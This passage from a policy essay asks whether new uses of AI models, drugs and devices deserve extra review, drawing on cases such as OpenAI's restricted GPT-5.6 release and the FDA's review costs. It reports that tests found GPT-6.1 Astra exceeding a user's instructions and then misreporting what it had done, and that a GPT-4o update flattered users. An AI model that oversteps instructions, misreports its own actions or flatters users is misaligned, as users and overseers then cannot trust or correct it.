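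A permit for each new city would therefore have missed some of these problems. San Francisco, for example, was already approved when its power cut happened. Waymo could have noticed the danger by asking how many cars might need help at once, which depends more on the size of the fleet than on whether the city is new to Waymo.

### Restricted releases of AI models

AI developers have also released models in stages. OpenAI did so in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. OpenAI released the full model nine months after the first version and reported no strong evidence of misuse during that time.

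In 2024 many specialists considered other precautions more useful than staged deployment. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, including staged deployment. It was not among the eight measures that the survey identified as priorities, which included outside audits, incident reports and risk assessments before release. Respondents gave their opinions after being told to imagine the measures working well, and fewer than one in ten came from industry. Two years later, restricted release was common for the most capable models.

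| Model | What happened in 2026 | Main reason | Delay to general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI opened it to selected partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July | A more capable model | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google opened it to vetted security experts on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October | A more capable model | 13 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release it had planned for October | Poor results in safety tests | No new date announced |

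The US government asked for the limit on GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials cited security concerns, and that the government had never before made such a request ahead of a release. OpenAI's own explanation was closer to an argument from novelty. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the strongest model in the series had not crossed OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks. But it adds that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used", and gives this uncertainty and the jump in capability as the reason for a phased release. In effect, OpenAI took extra steps despite an acceptable risk estimate because the estimate could not cover every use. However, the new model prompted these steps, since OpenAI did not restrict new uses of older models.

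Google restricted access to Argon to keep it from hackers, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google gathered feedback from vetted experts before it opened the model to everyone, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Both previews were short, which suggests that neither exposed a fault that took long to repair. OpenAI wanted to know whether its safeguards stopped attackers and whether they interfered with legitimate work, and skilled partners can test both within days. But testing by security experts will not show what happens when teenagers ask the model about their friendships or when a claims office relies on it for a year.

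IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, both already in daily use, so the decision did not concern a new use. An organisation that follows the ordinary rule would also stop a release when tests show too much risk. The case therefore supports careful testing but offers little evidence on whether newness deserves extra weight.

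Passing the same tests later would not fully answer the worry. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, said that tests cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. He wanted evidence that any improvement would hold beyond the tests that exposed the problem. Andrea Baronchelli, another researcher quoted there, added that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict how they will behave in a group. Waymo's cars had shown a simple version of this problem in San Francisco.

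### Uses that nobody proposed

A trigger needs someone to propose a new use. Many uses instead develop gradually after release, through choices that no single person reviews.

Medicine has the longest record of extra steps for new uses. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for a condition the regulator has not approved it to treat, which is called off-label use. In a 2016 study of about 46,000 patients in Quebec, Tewodros Eguale and colleagues found that side effects ended treatment 19.7 times per 10,000 person-months for off-label uses and 12.5 times for approved ones. After they adjusted for differences between the patients, the off-label rate was 44% higher.

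That comparison is unusually useful because the drugs were already on the market and only their uses differed. When strong scientific evidence supported an off-label use, its rate was about 10% higher than that of approved uses, a gap that could be due to chance. Without such evidence, the rate was 54% higher. This fits the suggestion that caution should depend more on missing evidence than on newness itself. The study isn't conclusive, because patients who receive unproven treatments may be harder to treat in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and some off-label uses are decades old. It also had no forecasts to compare with the results, so it cannot show that doctors underestimated the risk.

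ChatGPT acquired a new use, deeply personal advice, in much the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It later wrote that it should have recognised how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for such advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

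A small first stage failed here even though it ran as intended, because OpenAI measured whether users approved of the answers, and people may well approve of flattery that harms them. A longer trial with the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. Nobody had a reason to order a special review, because the update was routine and the use was new only in that users had changed what they asked for.

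OpenAI and academic economists found that about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 concerned relationships or personal reflection. With some 18 billion messages a week, that would be about 340 million. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A company can find a use like this, which is a small share of the total but involves many people, by regularly counting what people ask for. It can then order a review when the number passes a limit it set beforehand. Few companies seem to prepare for this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers must look beyond a system's intended uses, and reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse it.

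Developers can also ask the model itself to be careful. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks them to strongly favour conventional behaviour by default when their guidelines do not cover a situation.

### What the delays cost

Delays are much easier to count than the faults that extra steps catch. When a review leads a company to correct a fault before release, outsiders rarely hear about it. Most of the known cases therefore come from stages that ended in a visible mishap, such as Zoox's collision, and they probably understate what the extra steps achieve.

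The best figures on delay come from medical devices. In a 2017 study, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that high-risk devices that were the first of their kind in the United States spent 7.2 months longer in review than later ones of the same kind, an increase of 34%. She estimated that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first, perhaps because they could not afford the wait.

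Stern also found that review times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell considerably once the FDA had published clear guidelines for that kind of device. Much of the delay seems to have come from companies and reviewers not knowing what evidence would be enough. A regulator could keep the extra steps for new uses and still reduce the delay by stating in advance which tests a new use has to pass.

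Companies pay higher FDA application fees for new kinds of medical devices, even less risky ones. In the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA charged most companies about $26,000 to review a device as equivalent to an existing one, about $174,000 to review a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, and about $579,000 for the full approval process. These fees are small beside the cost of clinical trials, but they give a maker one more reason to describe a new use as an old one.

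In the running example, a delay of 13 days, like those for GPT-5.6 and Argon, would cost the operator about $36,000 in expected gain. A delay of 7.2 months would cost $600,000, which is more than the $360,000 that a first stage of 10,000 cases was worth. The longer review would be worth its cost only if it found dangers that the first stage would miss, such as the clerks' loss of skill.

When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, it argued that a government preview should not become the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order in June had directed agencies to set up voluntary early access for up to 30 days. The harm from such a wait depends on what defenders would have done with the model in that time, and on whether attackers already had something as good.
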